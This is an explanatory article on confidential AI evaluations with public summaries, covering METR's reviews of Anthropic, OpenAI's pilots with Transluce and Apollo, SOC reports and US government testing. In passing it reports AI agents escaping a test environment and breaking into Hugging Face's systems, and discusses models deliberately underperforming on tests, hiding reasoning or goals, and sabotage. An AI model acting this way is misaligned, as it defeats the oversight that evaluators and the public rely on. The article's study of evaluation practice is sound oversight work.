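# Confidential evaluation with a public summary as a way of disclosing AI risk

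## What is a confidential evaluation with a public summary?

In a confidential evaluation with a public summary, an outsider examines an organisation's private information, promises to keep it secret, and publishes only a conclusion. In artificial intelligence (AI), the organisation is a developer, a company that builds AI models or systems. The outsider, called an evaluator, may be a nonprofit laboratory, an audit firm or a government institute. The public summary may be a shortened report, a one-line verdict or a grade on a short ordered scale such as AAA to D. Credit rating agencies have long used companies' confidential figures to produce published letter grades. In 2026, the nonprofit METR used internal data from the developer Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

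Users, insurers, investors and lawmakers all deal with AI systems from outside the company that developed them, and that company holds most of the evidence about risk. Some of that evidence is dangerous to release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, their proposal for regular outside audits, that developers already withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to build biological or chemical weapons. Other evidence is valuable to competitors. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that even someone who can only send a model questions and read its answers may be able to extract its training data or train a rival model on its output.

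The public has reason to doubt a developer's findings if the developer keeps the evidence to itself. The same company is racing to release products, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) reported for the news site Axios that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. Even an honest team can share a blind spot. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI cites protection against "self-confirmation" as one reason for bringing in outsiders.

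### The five steps

The arrangement has five steps: access, judgement, clearance of the text, publication, and use by the reader. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published the terms of a pilot it agreed with OpenAI in November 2026, so readers can see who controls each step in a real case.

The developer controls access. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices for six weeks, with access to a handful of models, the models' raw written reasoning, and a selection of the company's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand and decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests during the pilot. The risk is that the evaluator never sees the evidence that matters. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems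 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved in the breach.

The evaluator makes the judgement by choosing the tests, weighing the results and committing to a conclusion. The tests may miss an ability that only skilful prompting brings out, or one that the model hides by deliberately underperforming. How much an evaluator can catch also depends on the depth of the work. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which typically takes a few weeks to a few months, auditors can find dangerous abilities that surface under standard tests, but they largely take the company's statements at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment. Only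 at the highest level could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and Brundage and colleagues considered that level infeasible in January 2026.

The developer's most direct control over what the public learns is publication review, the right to read the report before it is published and ask for passages to be redacted. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may request redaction of intellectual property and "other non-public information". That category is broad, since nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public. Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Disputes go to OpenAI's executives and then to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance.

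Clearance goes wrong when the developer removes something that could change a reader's view of the conclusion. This can happen without bad faith. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person with knowledge of past dealings, who said that what a laboratory regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the evidence about a model's risk, leading to arguments and redactions. A partial safeguard is a redaction statement, in which the evaluator tells readers whether the developer removed anything and whether the conclusions depend on it. Transluce has kept the right to tell the public if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

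Either the evaluator or the developer may control publication. Transluce will release its own report. Brundage and colleagues also describe a route in which the company publishes a summary and the auditor attests that it is fair. If the developer decides whether to publish anything, it can commission several evaluations and release only the most favorable one, a practice known in finance as ratings shopping.

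The reader alone decides how to use the summary and can easily read too much into it. Brundage and colleagues offer a sample conclusion for a short audit: in three weeks of sending the system queries, the auditors found no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A hurried reader will remember this as "safe". But the conclusion doesn't cover what the auditors would have found in a fourth week, what the system can do with familiar attacks, or what the developer has changed since. Financial auditors have faced this problem for decades and call it the "expectations gap", because the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud when the auditor's task is more modest.

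### A long report and a short one: SOC 2 and SOC 3

Businesses routinely use confidential evaluations with public summaries. Suppose a company runs payroll for other firms on its own servers. Its customers want to know whether their employees' data is safe, but the company does not want to show strangers how its defences work. It therefore hires a certified public accountant to examine its security controls, the rules and mechanisms that protect the data. The accountant can report in two forms, SOC 2 and SOC 3 (SOC stands for System and Organization Controls).

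A SOC 2 report contains a description of the system, management's assertion that the description is fair and the controls are suitable, and the accountant's opinion on those points. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the fuller "Type 2" version, which covers a period of time instead of a single date, also describes the accountant's tests and their results. The audit firm Schellman classes SOC 2 as a restricted-use report, so it goes to customers and others with a defined need for it. A SOC 3 report is open to anyone, and companies often post it on their websites. It keeps the opinion and the assertion but shortens the description. According to Withum's *SOC 2 vs SOC 3 Compliance*, it leaves out the list of controls and the tests.

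Suppose the accountant checks forty employees who left during the year and finds that the payroll company closed two of their accounts a week late. The accountant judges this minor, because other controls would have blocked a login, and gives a favourable opinion. A customer with the SOC 2 report can read about the two accounts and decide that a week is too long when salaries and bank details are involved. A member of the public with the SOC 3 report learns only that the controls were effective throughout the period.

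The public reader can still infer that an independent, licensed professional examined a stated system over a stated period and that, in this professional's opinion, the controls gave "reasonable assurance" that the company met its commitments, the standard wording in Linford & Co's *SOC 3 Reports*. The reader cannot tell which controls exist, how hard the accountant tested them, or how close the company came to an unfavourable opinion, so two companies with identical SOC 3 reports may differ a great deal. The reader also cannot infer anything about systems outside the stated boundary or about the months since the period ended. The Journal of Accountancy cautions that even the long report helps a customer assess risk but does not relieve the customer of responsibility for it.

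Readers of a SOC 3 report have two advantages that readers of an AI summary mostly lack. First, accountants judge the controls against published criteria, whereas Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted criteria for auditing the most advanced AI systems. Second, many customers with money at stake have the long report and could notice if the short one was misleading. In the OpenAI pilot, Transluce will give its complete findings to the board committee, but no outside customer or competitor will be able to compare them with the public summary. Readers of that summary therefore have to rely more on the evaluator being reliable.

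### Three alternatives

Full publication would remove most of that weight. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues for something close to it in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). If evaluators publish only a high-level judgement, she writes, outsiders can hardly tell whether the investigation was any good, and companies can get away with hiring "overly-friendly evaluators". Her argument is especially strong for the risk that humans lose control of AI systems, because scientists have no settled way to measure that risk and a verdict rests on contestable judgement calls. Publishing evidence also lets rival developers learn safety methods from one another, which is hard to arrange privately. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's own report on the Hugging Face breach included an appendix on method but not the prompts or code that the investigators used. Her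 argument applies more strongly to summaries that give only a verdict than to those that include most of the evidence and leave out, say, instructions for an attack.

Self-reporting is cheap and quick, and nobody has better access than the developer. One weakness is that developers may occasionally lie. Another is that a careful developer spends heavily on safety, while a careless one can make similar claims for less. A reader who cannot tell them apart has no reason to reward the careful one. Brundage and colleagues identify this as adverse selection, in which hidden differences in quality let worse products undercut better ones.

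A developer could instead report only to a regulator, in secret. The regulator can see sensitive material and, unlike the public, may have the power to act on it. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed a mixed version in which commercially sensitive details of how developers build models would go to government alone, while information about risks and safeguards would also go to other participating developers and independent experts. They acknowledge that the two kinds of information are hard to separate, since a technique for making a model behave well can be both a safeguard and a trade secret. Their scheme also needs a government body that can keep secrets, understand the material, act on it and stay impartial. If nothing is published, citizens cannot tell whether the regulator checked the report and was satisfied or never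 read it. A public summary at least commits someone to a statement that later events could show to be wrong, and it can be published in addition to a full report to the regulator.

### Capture, error, poor access and lack of skill

If an evaluator publishes a verdict of "low risk" and the model then causes serious harm, many people will suspect capture, meaning that the evaluator has come to serve the developer's interests instead of the public's. Brundage and colleagues observe that even when an auditor's payment does not depend on the result, the auditor may still sense that future work or continued access does. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which removes one possible cause of capture. The prospect of continued access could still influence Transluce, because the two organisations intend to follow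 the pilot with a broader assessment in 2027 and have not settled its details.

The remedy for capture is to change what the evaluator stands to gain or lose. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside developers. The signatories ask that no reward depend on the findings, that companies not retaliate in court, and that evaluators be confident of keeping their funding after an unflattering report.

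Even an independent and capable evaluator with plenty of access will sometimes make honest mistakes, because any set of tests covers only a sample of what a model might do. It helps to have a second evaluator, a method that others can repeat, and a chance for the developer to correct factual errors before publication.

An evaluation can also fail because the evaluator has too little access. Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, is placing six people at OpenAI for four months. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo says OpenAI narrowed the work in ways that may prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users. A critic quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that none of the outside assessors could read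 OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo had secured OpenAI's agreement that it could publicly explain the limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo then did so, which is hard to reconcile with capture.

Better access terms are the obvious remedy, though depth of access matters more for some questions than for others. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far into a model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computing capacity it had. Queries and computing capacity mattered more than a view of the internals for estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. But access to the internals was decisive for detecting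 whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Both experiments used small models built for the purpose, so the size of the effects may not carry over to commercial systems. Still, the result suggests that deep access is most useful when the developer may be tampering with the evidence.

An evaluator with access and independence may still not know what to look for. A team that is expert in language models may misjudge a biological hazard, and it needs training or specialist partners rather than more documents. Bringing in specialists can conflict with preventing capture, because many of the people with the right skills hold shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members own them if they disclose it.

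A reader cannot tell from a single favourable summary which of these failures, if any, lies behind it. A long run of summaries gives some evidence, because honest errors should fall on both sides, while captured judgements should lean towards the developer. But poor access also skews summaries towards the developer, because evaluators miss problems they cannot look for. A developer can therefore make a favourable verdict more likely without corrupting the evaluator, by restricting what the evaluator sees. Transluce has promised to publish which access requests OpenAI approved and declined, so that record may be as informative to readers as the verdict.

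## What do outside evaluators of AI companies see, and what may they publish?

METR has reviewed Anthropic's work repeatedly since October 2025, and it usually tells readers what it read, whom it interviewed and what control Anthropic had over the text before publication. METR's access began with a private report and some written answers, and over the following year it grew to include desks inside the company. Anthropic's control over the text did not shrink as quickly. At different times, the company could veto a review, edit a summary, or remove any fact that was not already public.

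### A private report, a checklist and one interview

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in harmful ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by planting hidden weaknesses in code or corrupting the data used to train later models. Anthropic asked METR to give a public opinion on the argument. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team received the unredacted draft on 20 August, along with Anthropic's proposed redactions. Anthropic also shared a critique of the report by one of its internal teams and sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour.

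METR depended on Anthropic for facts about how the company had trained the models, so it asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist. This is a list of assumptions the evaluator wants to rely on, and the developer says whether it can confirm each one and briefly explains why. METR had used a similar list with OpenAI when it tested GPT-5, and wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading. The version for Anthropic covered whether anyone had trained the model in a way that would quietly weaken a dangerous ability, and whether the model had ever deliberately performed badly in tests. Another item asked Anthropic to confirm that it was not holding back anything else that researchers would consider essential. With that item on the list, a company with something to hide would have to put a false statement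 in writing, when it could usually just not mention the problem.

METR published the questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers. To check them, it asked to interview employees who had not seen them, and Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal messaging system. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose beliefs were not substantially inconsistent with the checklist. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing power used for its models had grown. With so little independent checking, a developer determined to mislead METR could probably have done so.

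An honest mistake was easier to catch, and METR caught one. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and evaluators read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions. If a developer penalises a model during training for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts, which makes a clean chain of thought weaker evidence of good behaviour. Anthropic first said that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later published information on how it had dealt with the problem in Opus 4 and two newer models.

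The correction mattered to the verdict because METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was over whether Opus 4 might have harmful goals it never wrote about, and training pressure made that more plausible. METR still judged it unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited. The episode is good evidence for confidential evaluation, since an outsider's question changed what a developer believed about its own model and the public learned of the change. But the first answer on the checklist was wrong, apparently in good faith, and a less persistent evaluator would have relied on it.

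### What the grades conveyed

METR graded Anthropic's claims for the rigour of the analysis and the adequacy of the information, and stated whether it agreed with each one. These were its grades for the overall conclusion and the three general claims behind it:

| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 adds very little catastrophic risk | Non-critical | Non-critical | Agree |
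| Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| Opus 4 is unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |

"Sufficient" means that METR found minor issues at most. "Non-critical" means that it found at least one significant issue but did not think the issue weakened the main conclusion much. METR gave none of the claims the third grade, "critical", which was for problems severe enough to make it reject the conclusion. The table is much more useful than the verdict of "very low" risk alone, because it shows that the argument was weakest on hidden reasoning and hidden goals.

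METR's grades apply to a report it had helped to improve. An earlier draft of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic then rewrote parts of the report and answered other points privately, and the published review lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues. The public got a better report, but the grades don't show how well Anthropic would have argued its case without a reviewer. They are also hard to compare over time, because in 2026 METR renamed the middle grade to "significant issue(s)" and left its meaning almost unchanged. A reader could mistake the new label for a sign of worse work.

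### Four tests for a redaction

METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication. METR informally understood that the review was meant to stop leaks, not to approve its conclusions. Anthropic made no changes.

Anthropic had also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages that the company was cutting from its own report. METR described the general scope of the cuts and considered whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. It also considered whether the cuts fairly balanced the company's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency, and whether they were material, which METR defined as bearing on any of its substantive disagreements with the report.

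METR found that the cuts were small and that Anthropic had marked each one in the public text, so readers could be confident that nothing was missing elsewhere. Most of the cuts were technical details of how Anthropic trains its models. The only material ones covered the growth in computing power behind Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. METR agreed that Anthropic should withhold the details but recommended summarising them, and Anthropic added a passage on what it had shared with METR.

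In March 2026 METR repeated the exercise for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted all five of Anthropic's cuts but had minor objections to two of them. It wanted the label on one changed from "public safety" to "public safety and operational security", and thought Anthropic could release some of the information in another with little downside.

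The four tests do not cover evidence that was never in the developer's report. For the March review, METR privately asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and it did not assess which of the answers the company should have published. Some of the answers changed METR's findings. METR had raised a significant issue about whether the exercises used to train Opus 4.6 encouraged it to seek power. After Anthropic shared the results of its checks on those exercises, METR downgraded the issue to minor. Another issue was about why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research, and METR dropped it once Anthropic explained the cause. METR marked the dropped issue as "resolved by private correspondence", so readers do not know what explanation satisfied METR.

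METR also published facts from the same correspondence that were awkward for Anthropic. Anthropic's automated check had failed to run on 4% of the training exercises. One of Anthropic's reported experiments had methodological problems that probably made the model look more capable of covert action than it was. This slightly reassured METR about the model, but also made it slightly worried that other experiments in the report might contain unnoticed errors.

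### A sound conclusion on poor evidence

METR's next review, in May 2026, dealt with a different danger, the risk that AI might automate research and development and speed up progress beyond anyone's control. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe in this way. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

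METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the survey's most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. The survey's title and headings also hinted at the answer the company expected. Five people at first gave a less reassuring reply. Anthropic contacted them individually to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result, which readers of the public report could not have discovered, was fifteen people below 50% and one missing answer.

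METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. METR's grading scale is limited here because it reserves the worst grade, "critical", for problems that make METR reject the conclusion. A weak argument can therefore avoid that grade if outside evidence supports its conclusion. If METR had published only its verdict, Anthropic's report would have seemed to contain enough evidence for its conclusion.

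Anthropic planned to correct the survey result, and METR published two reviews, one of the original report, which it recommended readers use, and one that anticipated the changes. The miscount therefore remains on the public record. In October 2025, by contrast, readers learned only how many issues the earlier draft had contained.

The May terms let Anthropic veto publication altogether, as well as redact the review. METR disclosed the veto and said it existed because the two sides were still piloting the process. Anthropic used neither power, although the review was unflattering. It had also allowed METR to say publicly throughout that a review was under way, which discouraged a veto because outsiders would have noticed if no review appeared. A veto can still influence an evaluator who knows about it while writing, and METR said it aimed to limit future publication review to redactions.

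### A summary that Anthropic could edit

In September 2026 METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-deployment testing of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. That text appeared in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks.

Editing is harder for readers to detect than redaction, because a publisher can mark where text was removed, but an edited sentence looks like any other. METR approved the text, so it should contain nothing METR thought false. But an editor can also change the emphasis of a short text, and readers cannot tell whether Anthropic did. They know that it could have because METR put a note on independence at the top of its copy.

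METR's evidence also came mostly from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drew on background knowledge from its earlier work as well, and ran a small number of tests itself over ten business days. In the material accompanying the release, Anthropic stated that the model's effect on its internal AI research was in line with current trends and that METR's testing had "produced findings consistent with this assessment". Because METR had worked largely from Anthropic's figures, its findings were only partly a second opinion, though a reader would naturally take them as a fully independent one.

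### Embedded access and redacted evidence

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic, which had recently signed the White House Accord's pledge to work with outside evaluators, announced much deeper access for them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The stated aim was to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of Anthropic's systems and the company's own. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), said that the METR team had six people, with company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic would have no veto over publication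 of the risk analysis.

Three weeks later METR published its largest study of the company, on how much AI was accelerating AI research there. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held around fifteen interviews, compared with one a year earlier. METR called its access "unprecedented", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The access included data on several stages of training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

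In the redaction statement that opens its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that the table or the main text described every redaction important to its conclusions. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what had been removed.

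Anthropic and METR describe the limits on publication differently. Anthropic said it could not share information that would help malicious actors or that was commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. METR described a broader limit, stating that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the post. METR's statement is the better evidence for this study because it describes the terms of that particular document, on which work had begun two months before Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic's reasons describe how it meant to use its right to redact.

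The two accounts are compatible because the terms protect METR's conclusions much better than the argument for them. Anthropic could not suppress METR's judgement of the risk, but it could remove any unpublished fact that supported that judgement. METR could then tell readers that this had happened and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material.

Readers did receive one substantial line of evidence about how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic tracks its models with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Having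 seen all the private data, METR judged overall that the factor was about two, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

That range is about as wide as the one from the public calculation, so the secret evidence may have been less useful for estimating the size of the speed-up than for explaining its causes and likely future. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It also saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, who regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz thought the published figures were only the part of METR's case that it could show, and that the full case was stronger. Mowshowitz still considered the redactions acceptable in exchange for the study, and wanted the US Congress to obtain the full version.

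METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. Publication matters most for this kind of evidence, because other experts might interpret it differently. Cotra had complained in September that developers do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. If the claims are imprecise and the evidence is private, the public has to rely on the judgement of a few people.

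### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows how much can depend on the wording of a summary. The company published one version and gave METR a private one. In the public version, it wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported on 14 August that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

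The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports METR's comparison of the two. In the private text, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was slightly under two, and the company thought the true figure was probably lower, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR found from the private numbers that one of the company's main measures pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

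The public sentence would have been literally true of both 1.97 and 1.2. At 1.2 times the old speed, a year's worth of progress takes ten months. At 1.97 times, it takes about 6.1 months, roughly three days longer than the six months it takes at exactly twice the speed. A reader of the public report could not tell where in that range Anthropic was. The private report put the company close to two, but its estimate was too uncertain to show whether the true figure was above or below that.

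Anthropic can partly defend "not yet" as its honest best guess, because it believed its estimate was probably too high. But it had also written that the opposite was plausible, and it left that out of the public sentence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for this danger, which few readers would have suspected from the public wording.

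The case supports confidential evaluation, since METR could compare the two versions only because it had seen both. Anthropic could have redacted the private wording and the figures behind it, but it let METR publish them. But readers of the August coverage waited almost twelve weeks for the correction, while the company's models kept improving. It is also unclear how much the correction changed minds. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in a September system card, and he was surprised that so many people, including some at METR, had expected less.

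### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's terms for its pilot with Transluce allow redactions as broad as those in METR's terms with Anthropic, and they give the evaluator a similar right to tell readers how the redactions affect the report. They are stricter about models that the developer uses only internally. Transluce may not publish any results on these models, whereas METR could include them in its published trend. According to Mowshowitz, the recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and with only the public models, a reader could have argued that progress had not accelerated in general. A rule like OpenAI's would have prevented METR from publishing the higher estimate.

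METR has also worked with OpenAI. METR's *Updates* page includes a June 2026 summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and an October 2025 account of its advice on experiments with gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. For gpt-oss, METR reviewed OpenAI's methods, then published its recommendations and how OpenAI had responded to them. Reviewing methods requires less access than an independent test, and the published responses let readers check whether the developer acted on the advice.

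Google DeepMind is harder to assess. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. But its list of updates up to November 2026 includes no review of a Google DeepMind model or risk report, and so no redaction statement to compare with Anthropic's. An outsider cannot tell from this whether METR had little access, found little of interest or could not publish. METR's staff are unlikely to explain, because METR warns them in its rules that even confirming a lack of access to something can give information away.

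### The burden of keeping secrets

That warning is part of a confidentiality policy that METR described in February 2026. The policy sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed within METR. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model. They refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda" and avoid naming the developer, even among themselves. Each of these evaluations gets its own secret copy of the software, and nobody else at METR can read the model's output. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. METR also warns them about calendar entries that appear on meeting-room screens, and about betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge.

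These precautions can lower the quality of the work, because colleagues are an evaluator's most accessible source of criticism and a silo excludes most of them. When METR began its first review in August 2025, only a small group of its staff could discuss Anthropic's report, and the rest of the core staff joined later. Outside formal reports, the rules also limit staff to commenting on developers on the basis of public information. METR asks them to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has anything close to a certain ability. Such a statement from someone with inside access would reveal something about every company's unreleased models, but legislators might want exactly that information from an evaluator.

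Holding confidential information also makes an evaluator a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and used up a large amount of credit on public AI models. In May, it saw attackers systematically probing its systems, including a failed attempt to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security. It already restricted logins to approved devices, controlled which programs could run on its computers and commissioned security tests at least once a year. It also held a SOC 2 Type I certification, which is itself based on a confidential evaluation and covers a single date. A small university group with equal scientific skill might struggle to afford these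 measures, so developers may have few evaluators to choose from, for reasons unrelated to independence.

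## What does government testing of AI models tell the public?

Governments also test AI models, often before release and under similar promises of confidentiality. They know things about hostile states and criminal groups that METR does not, and they charge the developer nothing. In May 2026 the American testing centre reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Few of the results are public, and most of the public ones are about Chinese models that anyone could already use. The British institute has published more about models to which American companies restricted access.

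### The American agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements in return.

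Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Most of its published evaluations carry the name CAISI.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not say which terms had changed, but the emphasis in the stated purpose shifted from safe and trustworthy AI in 2024 to national security and a clear view of "the state of international AI competition"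 in 2026. The 2026 announcement did not mention the British institute.

NIST disclosed more about the access developers give CAISI than about the terms of that access. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. A publicly released model will refuse many dangerous requests, so a tester who sees only refusals cannot tell whether the model lacks an ability or its safeguards are blocking it. Experts from across government also take part in the testing through the TRAINS Taskforce.

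The agreements allow testing in classified environments. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the models "will be tested" there, but NIST wrote only that the agreements support such testing, so some of the work may be unclassified. In a classified setting, officials can base a test on secret intelligence about a real adversary's methods, but even an outline of the results may then reveal some of that intelligence.

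NIST's announcements leave out how long before release a developer must hand over a model, whether it can refuse a request, and who decides what to publish. They also leave out whether a developer can demand redactions, which METR usually discloses about its own terms with developers. If no report appears, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer blocked it, officials withheld it, or nobody wrote one. In May, the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website about the three new agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The text survives, partly because NIST had emailed it to subscribers.

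### Eight reports, two on unreleased American models

NIST has published eight evaluations of named models since the first agreements:

| Published | Model | Developer | Status when tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic | Unreleased; joint test with the UK |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | Unreleased; joint test with the UK |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | Already public |
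| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Already public |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Already public |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Already public |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Already public; joint test with the UK |
| August 2026 or later | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Already public |

CAISI had published five of these reports when it announced its total of more than 40 evaluations. If that total covers all of CAISI's testing, it had published at most one evaluation in eight. But NIST gave the figure while describing evaluations under its agreements with developers. If the total covers only those evaluations, only the two reports from 2024 count, and the published share is at most one in twenty. Both fractions are rough, because one report can cover several models and NIST may count each round of testing separately.

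The two joint reports of 2024 covered the models' abilities in biology, cyberattack and software development, and appeared within about a month of each model's release. Every later report is about a Chinese model. CAISI needed no developer's permission for those tests, and a well-equipped university could have done much of the same work. The public therefore has no recent CAISI results from tests that require a government's private access, and it has no other way to get them.

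In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews, at least for a time. NIST still lists three evaluations of Chinese models from July onwards, and has since released draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) therefore went too far when it reported in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The order also changed less for American models than the news suggested, because CAISI had already gone about eighteen months without publishing a report on a partner's unreleased model.

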